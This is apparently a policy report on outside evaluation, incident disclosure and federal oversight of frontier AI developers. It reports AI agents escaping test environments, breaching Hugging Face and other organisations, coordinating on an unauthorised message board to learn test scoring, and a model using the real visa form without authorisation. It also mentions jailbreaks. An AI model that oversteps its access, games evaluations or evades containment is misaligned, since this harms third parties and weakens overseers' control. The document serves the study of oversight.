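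Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that "We redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that he argued the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the danger METR was worried about. This argument is serious, but it would also justify hiding nearly anything about how a leading company makes progress. A second group of evaluators, bound by the same secrecy, could check METR's reasoning without revealing anything to competitors.

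### Testing through an ordinary account

A researcher can open an account and question a model without an invitation from the company. She can choose her own subject and publish whatever she finds, and she doesn't need to stay on good terms with the company. This is a good way to find out, for example, whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice to teenagers, because teenagers use the same product.

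Testing the product is a poor way to study the underlying model. If the product refuses a request, an outside researcher may not know whether the model refused or a separate classifier blocked it. The developer can change the product between tests. The researcher also can't see how the developer's employees use the model, or test a model the developer hasn't released.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels its evaluations of GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships with the developers. METR evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without company involvement. Both publish their models' weights, so an evaluator doesn't need their permission.

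Contracts also limit what outside researchers can test. OpenAI's bans on reverse engineering, automated extraction of answers and getting around safeguards apply to researchers too, but a researcher has to try to get around a safeguard to find out whether it works. To the company, her requests may look the same as a criminal's. She could lose the account she needs to finish her study, and perhaps her university's accounts too. A cautious researcher may therefore avoid the subject, and no one will know how many studies were never done for this reason.

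An outside researcher might worry about being sued or prosecuted. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and a study of whether a chatbot gives biased or harmful answers may not count as security research.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two protections for researchers who test a developer's models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting what they find. A legal safe harbor would commit the developer not to sue them, and a technical safe harbor would protect their accounts from suspension. The technical safe harbor may matter more in practice, because a developer can close an account much faster than it can pursue a lawsuit, which takes years.

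One objection to a safe harbor is that criminals would claim to be researchers. To address this, a developer could ask researchers to register projects in advance and let an independent body, such as a group of universities, decide who qualifies. The developer could still block any request that seemed about to cause real harm. Many software companies already have similar arrangements with people who look for security holes in their products. However, a safe harbor would not give anyone access to internal records or unreleased models, which the most alarming events of 2026 involved.

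### How the 2026 incidents came out

Hugging Face caught and contained the July attack by OpenAI's agents, reported it to the police and published a notice on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it and said so publicly the next day, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

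OpenAI's warning came too late to help the victim much. Willison (2026) describes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* how OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. That was how OpenAI found out that its agents had carried out the attack Hugging Face had announced.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, the earliest in April. Anthropic had meant to isolate the test environments from the internet but had misconfigured them.

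| Event | When it happened | First public disclosure | Who disclosed it first | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attack on Hugging Face | Ended 13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face | 3 days |
| OpenAI's responsibility for the attack | OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July | 21 July | OpenAI | 8 days after the attack, 1 day after discovery |
| Earlier behaviour that led to the attack | Emerged in May | 26 August | OpenAI | At least 87 days |
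| Breaches of three organisations by Anthropic's models | From April | 30 July | Anthropic | At least 91 days for the earliest tests |

A company can't disclose a breach it hasn't noticed, so the 91-day delay may reflect poor monitoring more than secrecy. OpenAI went public within a day of discovering its part in the July attack, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. CyberScoop reported that, by OpenAI's own account, the behaviour behind the attack had emerged more than two months before it.

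Other cases became public in different ways. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face attack. The press reported a case involving Google's Gemini before it was confirmed. A victim, two developers and some journalists revealed these incidents, none of which came to light through a system card or a pre-release test.

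There may be many more incidents that outsiders don't know about. When California sued OpenAI in November, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim, and some of the 80 may be minor. But even if only a quarter were serious, that would be 20 incidents, and the public had heard about very few of them.

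An ordinary customer could hardly have predicted the attack. OpenAI wrote in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that its product guardrails would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. The agents were running in a research environment, so even a customer who tested the public product thoroughly would have been testing a safer setup than the one that failed.

A rule requiring immediate publication would have its own drawbacks. The first account of an incident is often wrong, and publishing a weakness before the victim has repaired it could help others exploit it. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach notes that OpenAI later added that its agents had also made limited use of four accounts on outside services. He doesn't consider such a correction a failure if the company dates it and doesn't hide it. A company could avoid most of these problems by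 telling the victim privately at once and the public somewhat later. Some state and European laws now set deadlines for reporting certain incidents to officials.

### What METR could examine at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate what its agents had done. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They published 91 pages on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account, according to Fortune (2026).

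METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. The investigators judged that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. The investigators' visit was worthwhile because OpenAI had not previously explained the agents' motives in this depth. They also said that, except where they had noted it, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

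The main limit was the period the investigators could study. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says OpenAI set the scope as 7 to 13 July, while Redwood Research's web version of the report gives a longer period, from 26 June. Either way, the investigation did not cover May, when the behaviour emerged, or most of the weeks in which OpenAI missed the warning signs. The investigators could describe the agents' conduct well, but the investigation was not designed to establish how OpenAI's training had produced such agents or whether the company's managers should have stopped them sooner.

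According to The Decoder, METR later said that a full investigation would require running every model involved, reading complete records of the agents' actions, interviewing staff, and searching the training data for similar episodes. Ideally, investigators would also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. Retraining could be expensive because it repeats part of the original training, but it would provide much better evidence of a cause than reading logs.

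American air accident investigators don't depend on an airline's permission in this way. They can demand records and interview the crew, and the airline can't choose which week of a plane's maintenance history they study.

### Whether the embedded evaluators have started

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. This access was meant to let evaluators watch a model during training, talk to staff and check whether the company was keeping its own safety commitments. Someone testing a finished model can't do any of these things.

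Publication soon became a problem in the negotiations. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control". As late as 5 October, however, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

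On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started its programme and begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* adds that six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto what METR concludes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR may challenge them publicly.

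METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research came from an earlier arrangement, as McCandlish pointed out. It therefore isn't the first result of the new arrangement, and its heavy redactions don't prove that the new one will work the same way.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting company Accenture, through Accenture's AI business, Faculty. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

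Accenture is an awkward choice because Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially, yet it pays for Accenture's evaluation work and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it assesses. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a partner, while a small nonprofit paid by Anthropic might not be. But the joint business's managers would presumably prefer a favorable report.

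OpenAI moved more slowly and has offered less. On 22 September, it published principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay makes sense for a security hole, but without a firm deadline a company could use it to keep bad news quiet until after a release. OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

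| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run, less than METR had proposed |
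| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the most useful account of its terms of access to OpenAI's models. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff were to have access for six weeks from early December to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI pays for computing but doesn't pay Transluce. OpenAI also approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

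Transluce says this is "not comparable" to an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's Slack. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer is therefore unlikely to use this route to report that her manager rushed a safety test.

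OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Transluce expects a longer second assessment, with broader access, in early 2027. But there were also no standards in September, when Altman promised employee-level access.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and deserves some credit because nobody forced it to. He points out that none of the four partners will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired agree that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside assessors bargain for small improvements in access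 and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The three had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation and knew what assessors had been able to see, though they may resent their dismissal.

Qualified evaluators are also scarce. METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. To prevent leaks, one measure under discussion in October would have stopped evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If the companies applied such a rule to whole organisations, each would need its own equivalent of METR, and nobody could compare the two companies from the inside.

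Some of the evaluators' findings may be useful even if the public never reads them. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. It can also complain directly to the committee about access. The committee would then have evidence about OpenAI's internal models that did not come from the executives who want to release them.

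## Voluntary federal testing and pledges

Like METR and Transluce, the federal government has mostly had to ask developers for access to their models. Since 2023, two presidents have asked developers to test their models, let officials try them early and hire auditors, but only one of these requests had the force of law.

### The 2023 commitments and Biden's order

In 2023, fifteen leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden. Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The companies promised, among other things, to let outsiders help test their models before release, to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased weights from theft, but they faced no penalty for breaking these promises.

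In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and three co-authors scored the sixteen companies on how well they had kept their commitments, based on what each had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero. Some of those eleven may have had good security that they didn't describe, since publishing the details could help attackers, but outsiders then can't know whether they kept the commitment.

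Biden went further in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. The order applied mainly to the government itself, according to *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the policy database AGORA. But it required any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its protection of the weights, and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences.

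The Defense Production Act made reporting a legal duty, but a company could report that its model had done badly in a test and still release it the next day. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required quarterly reports. It had not finalized the regulation when President Trump revoked the executive order four months later.

### What CAISI can do

The Biden administration also created an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that publishes technical standards. The Trump administration kept it but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It got a third name in autumn 2026, after Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*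 calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The office has had no power over developers under any of these names. It relies on NIST's general authority to do research and develop standards, so it can't demand a model, inspect a company's computers or block a release. It gets closed models through agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, giving the office access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the office and its British counterpart tested the abilities of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in biology, cyberattacks and software development.

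If CAISI finds something alarming, it can tell the developer and warn other agencies, but the developer can still release the model. CAISI does not need permission to test models with published weights, and in autumn 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The American government can therefore examine some Chinese models more freely than the leading American ones.

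CAISI also has little money. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, reports that its annual budget is $15 million, while Britain's AI Security Institute has nearly $90 million. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one. Testing requires expensive computing and people who could earn far more at the companies whose models they test. Anthropic's planned investment in its evaluation work with Accenture comes to at least $200 million a year, or 13 times CAISI's budget.

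### The order of June 2026

When Trump decided after all that the government should look at frontier models before release, he gave the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks. The order he signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the NSA's director decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department is only consulted, and a May draft did not include even that role, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

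The order required officials to develop a classified way of measuring how well models carry out cyberattacks and to choose a threshold. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building crosses that threshold. If the model does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose those partners, which might include a bank or a power company that wants to find its own weaknesses before attackers get similar tools.

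The order's 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as coming before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to a few banks on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 December, officials could start testing on 1 September, three months before the public launch. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that gave officials two days would still be following the order. BGR reports that some in the industry had wanted a maximum of 14 days instead of the 90 in the May draft.

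The threshold concerns only cyberattacks, so it would not cover a model that could help someone design a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking. Because the tests are classified, outsiders can't judge whether the NSA has set the threshold sensibly. Some of this secrecy is justified, because attackers could learn from a published test which techniques the government worries about most, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it.

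Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create any mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new models. That clause doesn't limit what agencies can do under other laws, and ten days later the government used its export control powers to restrict Anthropic's newest models.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed it, but complained in Newsday that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Warner is right about the change of direction, but the two orders differ in that Biden's required companies to submit information, while Trump's invites them to provide the model itself. Officials can learn more from a model than from a company's account of it, but companies can decline to provide one.

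### How voluntary the testing is

The administration finished the testing framework by its 1 August deadline. It would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. No public list shows which models have been through the process, so outsiders cannot say how many developers have taken part or whether a test has ever delayed a release.

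The best-documented case came before the framework was ready. In late June, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners, whose details it shared with the authorities. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* quotes Sam Altman as saying he didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI called the arrangement temporary and said this level of government access should not become permanent.

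OpenAI agreed to this two weeks after government action led Anthropic to take its best models offline. Refusing a government request so soon afterwards would have been risky. Mondaq's *License To Model* argues that the threat of export controls stands behind the whole voluntary framework. TechTarget notes that taking part may also be an unofficial requirement for businesses with government contracts.

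By July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A White House official denied this to CNBC and, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, said that cooperation was voluntary and that companies still chose when and how widely to release their models.

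Both accounts could be true, because a company can make the final decision and still feel that it has only one safe answer. If so, the arrangement has some of the effects of a licence without the usual protections. An agency that issues licences normally has to publish its criteria, decide by a deadline and give reasons, and an applicant can appeal to a court. The June order states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. If officials kept a hospital off a list of trusted partners, the hospital might never learn why, or even that they had considered it.

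### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the meeting but didn't sign. The missing signatures matter because Microsoft and Amazon sell access to other developers' closed models through their cloud services.

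The companies promised four layers of checks, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the wording. The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed on some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Layer | What the companies promised | Date agreed in December | What remains open |
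|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and use for dangerous abilities, and make sure they don't hack other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards must be |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can stop a release |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see and who reads the findings |
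| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal team and the auditor | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | What counts as independent |

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. They also don't have to publish the results or report accidents to a regulator, and they face no penalty for leaving. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

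The auditor's task is also narrow. Under the accord, an auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what those controls are intended to do. Suppose a company's policy is to have staff review a random 1% of its agents' sessions. An auditor could confirm that staff did review 1% and give the company a clean report, even though an agent that misbehaved in a single session would have a 99% chance of escaping review. A useful audit would also assess whether 1% was enough, which requires a standard that the company didn't write alone.

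The companies have promised to meet regularly to agree on such standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development. An agreement among competitors on how slowly to release their products can closely resemble price fixing. The December dates are also in an odd order, since the companies are to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the auditors to check.

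The board committee's effect will vary by company. At Meta, Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace any committee member who opposes him. OpenAI's foundation already had a safety committee that could halt a release, which is more than the accord requires.

### Whether the companies have complied

By early December, none of the accord's deadlines had arrived, but some companies had already done part of what they promised. Anthropic had brought in METR and Accenture, and its board had a safety committee. OpenAI had named four outside assessors. On 12 September, more than two weeks before the accord, both companies had promised to let in outside evaluators, so they would probably have done these things without it.

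The steps Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have taken by 31 December will be more informative. But outsiders will need to know more than whether each company has hired somebody, because a company could meet its December target by hiring an accounting firm to inspect a few documents.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

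The Force has 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI, or until 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. At its first meeting in mid-October, it adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study three kinds of risk. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) lists them as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models and accountability for them.

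MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* quotes Clayton as saying that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat". But according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, Trump's announcement did not indicate what authority the Force would have, and nothing published at the time gave it a role in enforcing the accord. Its members do have powers in their regular jobs. Ferguson's commission, for example, can investigate companies, so an AI developer would be unwise to ignore him even though the Force itself can't fine anyone.

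The Force's most concrete work so far concerns incident reporting. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department between May and August. The model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of the form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and used that (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of the applications and said its systems had never been compromised.

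The Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But no federal law required Anthropic to report the applications. The government learned about them because Anthropic chose to tell it, and the Force might never contact a company that stayed silent about a similar mistake. Clayton has said that mandatory reporting is under consideration, and Michael is designing a process for companies to report incidents to federal officials.

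On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The practices include giving an agent as little access as it needs, preparing ways to shut it down quickly, and assuming that it will often find and exploit mistakes in its restrictions. According to National Law Review, the agencies also defined a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the operator's rules or security measures. The visa applications would probably qualify, because Anthropic had told the model to use the practice form.

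An agent that broke into a bank because a criminal had given it hidden instructions would not in itself count as a control incident, because the agencies would consider the agent to be following instructions. This definition makes sense for finding out when models go wrong by themselves, but a reporting system that used only this definition would miss some serious attacks. A company also might not know at first whether anybody had tampered with its agent. The agencies also defined a "near-miss" as a case in which an incident was foreseeable or about to happen but did not occur. Near-misses could be especially useful to report, because they are probably more common than disasters and less embarrassing to admit.

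Companies may still worry that an honest report will bring an investigation. If Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* is right, the Force urged federal agencies in November to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. American pilots can often avoid a penalty by promptly reporting their own mistakes, which probably makes flying safer. But pilots can lose their licences for mistakes they don't report. An AI company that would have faced no penalty for keeping quiet has much less to gain from leniency.

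### The case for asking

The administration had a testing framework two months after Trump ordered one, whereas the FRONTIER Act, a bill from July, was still pending in Congress in December. Officials can also revise a voluntary framework quickly when models change. A statute that defines frontier models by 10^26 operations may become outdated if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with much less computing, and Congress might take years to amend it.

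Most of the people who understand these models best work for the companies. Clayton wants a "candid" dialogue with them, and engineers may speak more freely to officials who can't fine their employer. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective if the government and others take part.

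Competition is another reason to keep oversight light. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* reports that DeepSeek charged about $0.87 per million output tokens for an open model when OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.5. If reviews delayed American models that already cost more, some customers would presumably switch to open models, which nobody can monitor or withdraw.

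These are good arguments for starting with voluntary arrangements, but weaker ones for relying on them alone. El Cronista reports that Clayton has compared his task to finance, where regulators and firms jointly developed ways of modelling risk. Those regulators could already demand a firm's records and penalise it, yet many banks' models still badly underestimated mortgage risk before the 2008 crisis. Regulators and firms in finance cooperated within a compulsory system, and AI developers have no such system at the federal level.

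Companies could also report candidly under a statute, which could keep their reports confidential and treat those that report promptly more gently than those that hide information. The June framework shows that a voluntary arrangement can be more secretive than a law, whose text Congress would have had to publish.

At least one of the accord's signatories, OpenAI, thinks that pledges are not enough. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to enact safety and security requirements and to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release. OpenAI may take this position partly because it wants a single national rule that it has helped to write. But a requirement would also cover developers that decline to sign an accord or to let CAISI test their models, and a developer that expects to do badly in a test has the most reason to decline.

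## Existing federal powers used on AI companies

AI developers must comply with export control orders and subpoenas, whereas signing an accord or lending officials a model is voluntary. Congress created such powers, mostly before frontier models existed, to deal with weapons technology, untrustworthy suppliers, false advertising and securities fraud. In 2026, officials used two of them against Anthropic. They took its best models off the market with a single letter, and barred it from military contracts after it refused to drop two limits on how the armed forces could use Claude.

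### The letter of 12 June

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government directed the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, and Anthropic switched off both models for everyone within hours.

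The Commerce Department kept the letter secret, but Bloomberg published it four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that it was an "is informed" letter, which the department's export office can use to tell a single company, confidentially, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the office had already used this tool to block sales of advanced chips to China, but that nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, required Anthropic to get an individually validated licence before letting any foreign national use either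 model.

The department cited two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review finds the second an odd choice, because the order covered all foreigners and identified no military-intelligence use.

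David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, publicly explained the government's reasons. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way around Fable's safeguards) that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after Anthropic refused.

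Anthropic disputed the danger. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a technique that essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Before the launch, the American and British governments and private testers had helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours, and none had found a jailbreak that worked broadly. Anthropic doubted that any developer could yet prevent every narrow jailbreak. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

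Both sides may have been describing the same demonstration, since programmers have to find a flaw before they can repair it, and attackers have to find it before they can exploit it. The important question was whether Fable found flaws that weaker models missed. Giving the same code to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and comparing the results could largely have settled it. Anthropic said it had confirmed that GPT-5.5 had the same level of capability. The export rules did not require Commerce to run such a comparison, or to show anyone the results if it had.

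### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

American citizens remained legally free to use Fable 5 throughout, but the Council on Foreign Relations called the order "tantamount to a blanket ban". Anthropic typically knows a customer's email address, payment details and internet address. An internet address shows roughly where a computer is, which is weak evidence of its owner's nationality. Under the export rules, a German with a green card counts as American, while a German on a temporary work visa counts as foreign, even if the two are neighbors. Anthropic may not know about a visa holder who uses her employer's account.

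Guessing users' nationalities would have been legally risky. If Anthropic had 100 million users and correctly identified the nationality of 99% of them, it would still have misjudged a million, and each foreigner it let in by mistake could have been a separate violation of export law. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. With such controls, a company could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans. But hundreds of millions of people would have to prove their citizenship to use a chatbot, and the company would have to keep that information safe.

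The order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, points out that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

Mythos 5 returned to selected American institutions on 26 June, and Fable 5 began returning on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Everhem's *The Anatomy of Algorithmic Export Control Revocation* reports that the department revoked its order. The June letter had offered a licence as the way to restore access, and Sacks had spoken of fixing the jailbreak. Export law has no published safety test that a company can pass to end such an order, so the restriction lasts until the department grants a licence or revokes the order.

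### Whether using a chatbot is an export

The lawfulness of the order depends largely on whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a foreigner's question. If she is inside the United States, the answer counts as an export only if it involves a "release" of technology or source code to her. Harvard Law Review argues that it does not, because a Fable user sends and receives text without seeing the weights or the code. The export office wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not enough, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing controls do not cover it.

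Giving someone in the United States the version of a program that users run doesn't count as an export under the rules, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Harvard Law Review makes this comparison in response to a possible government argument that a foreign competitor could copy much of a model by distillation.

Rozenshtein suggests a better theory for the government. The rules define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer explaining how to build a hacking tool might itself be a controlled export. Just Security makes a similar point about models that could write code for a missile's guidance system. But this theory covers only dangerous answers. To ban every answer, even recipes, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which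 was the point in dispute. The letter also restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Loveless sets out the government's case. Export controls have always covered intangible technology, and a frontier model has both civilian and military uses. That argument is strongest for the weights, which are a technology that someone could copy and take abroad. It would support restricting foreign employees who handle the weights, but it is a much weaker justification for cutting off ordinary customers, who never have access to them.

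Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later, which probably removed most of the reason for a court to decide the question. Challenges to future orders will face another difficulty, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from the usual court review of agency action. A company can appeal within the Commerce Department, or argue in court that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it can't simply argue that the decision was unreasonable.

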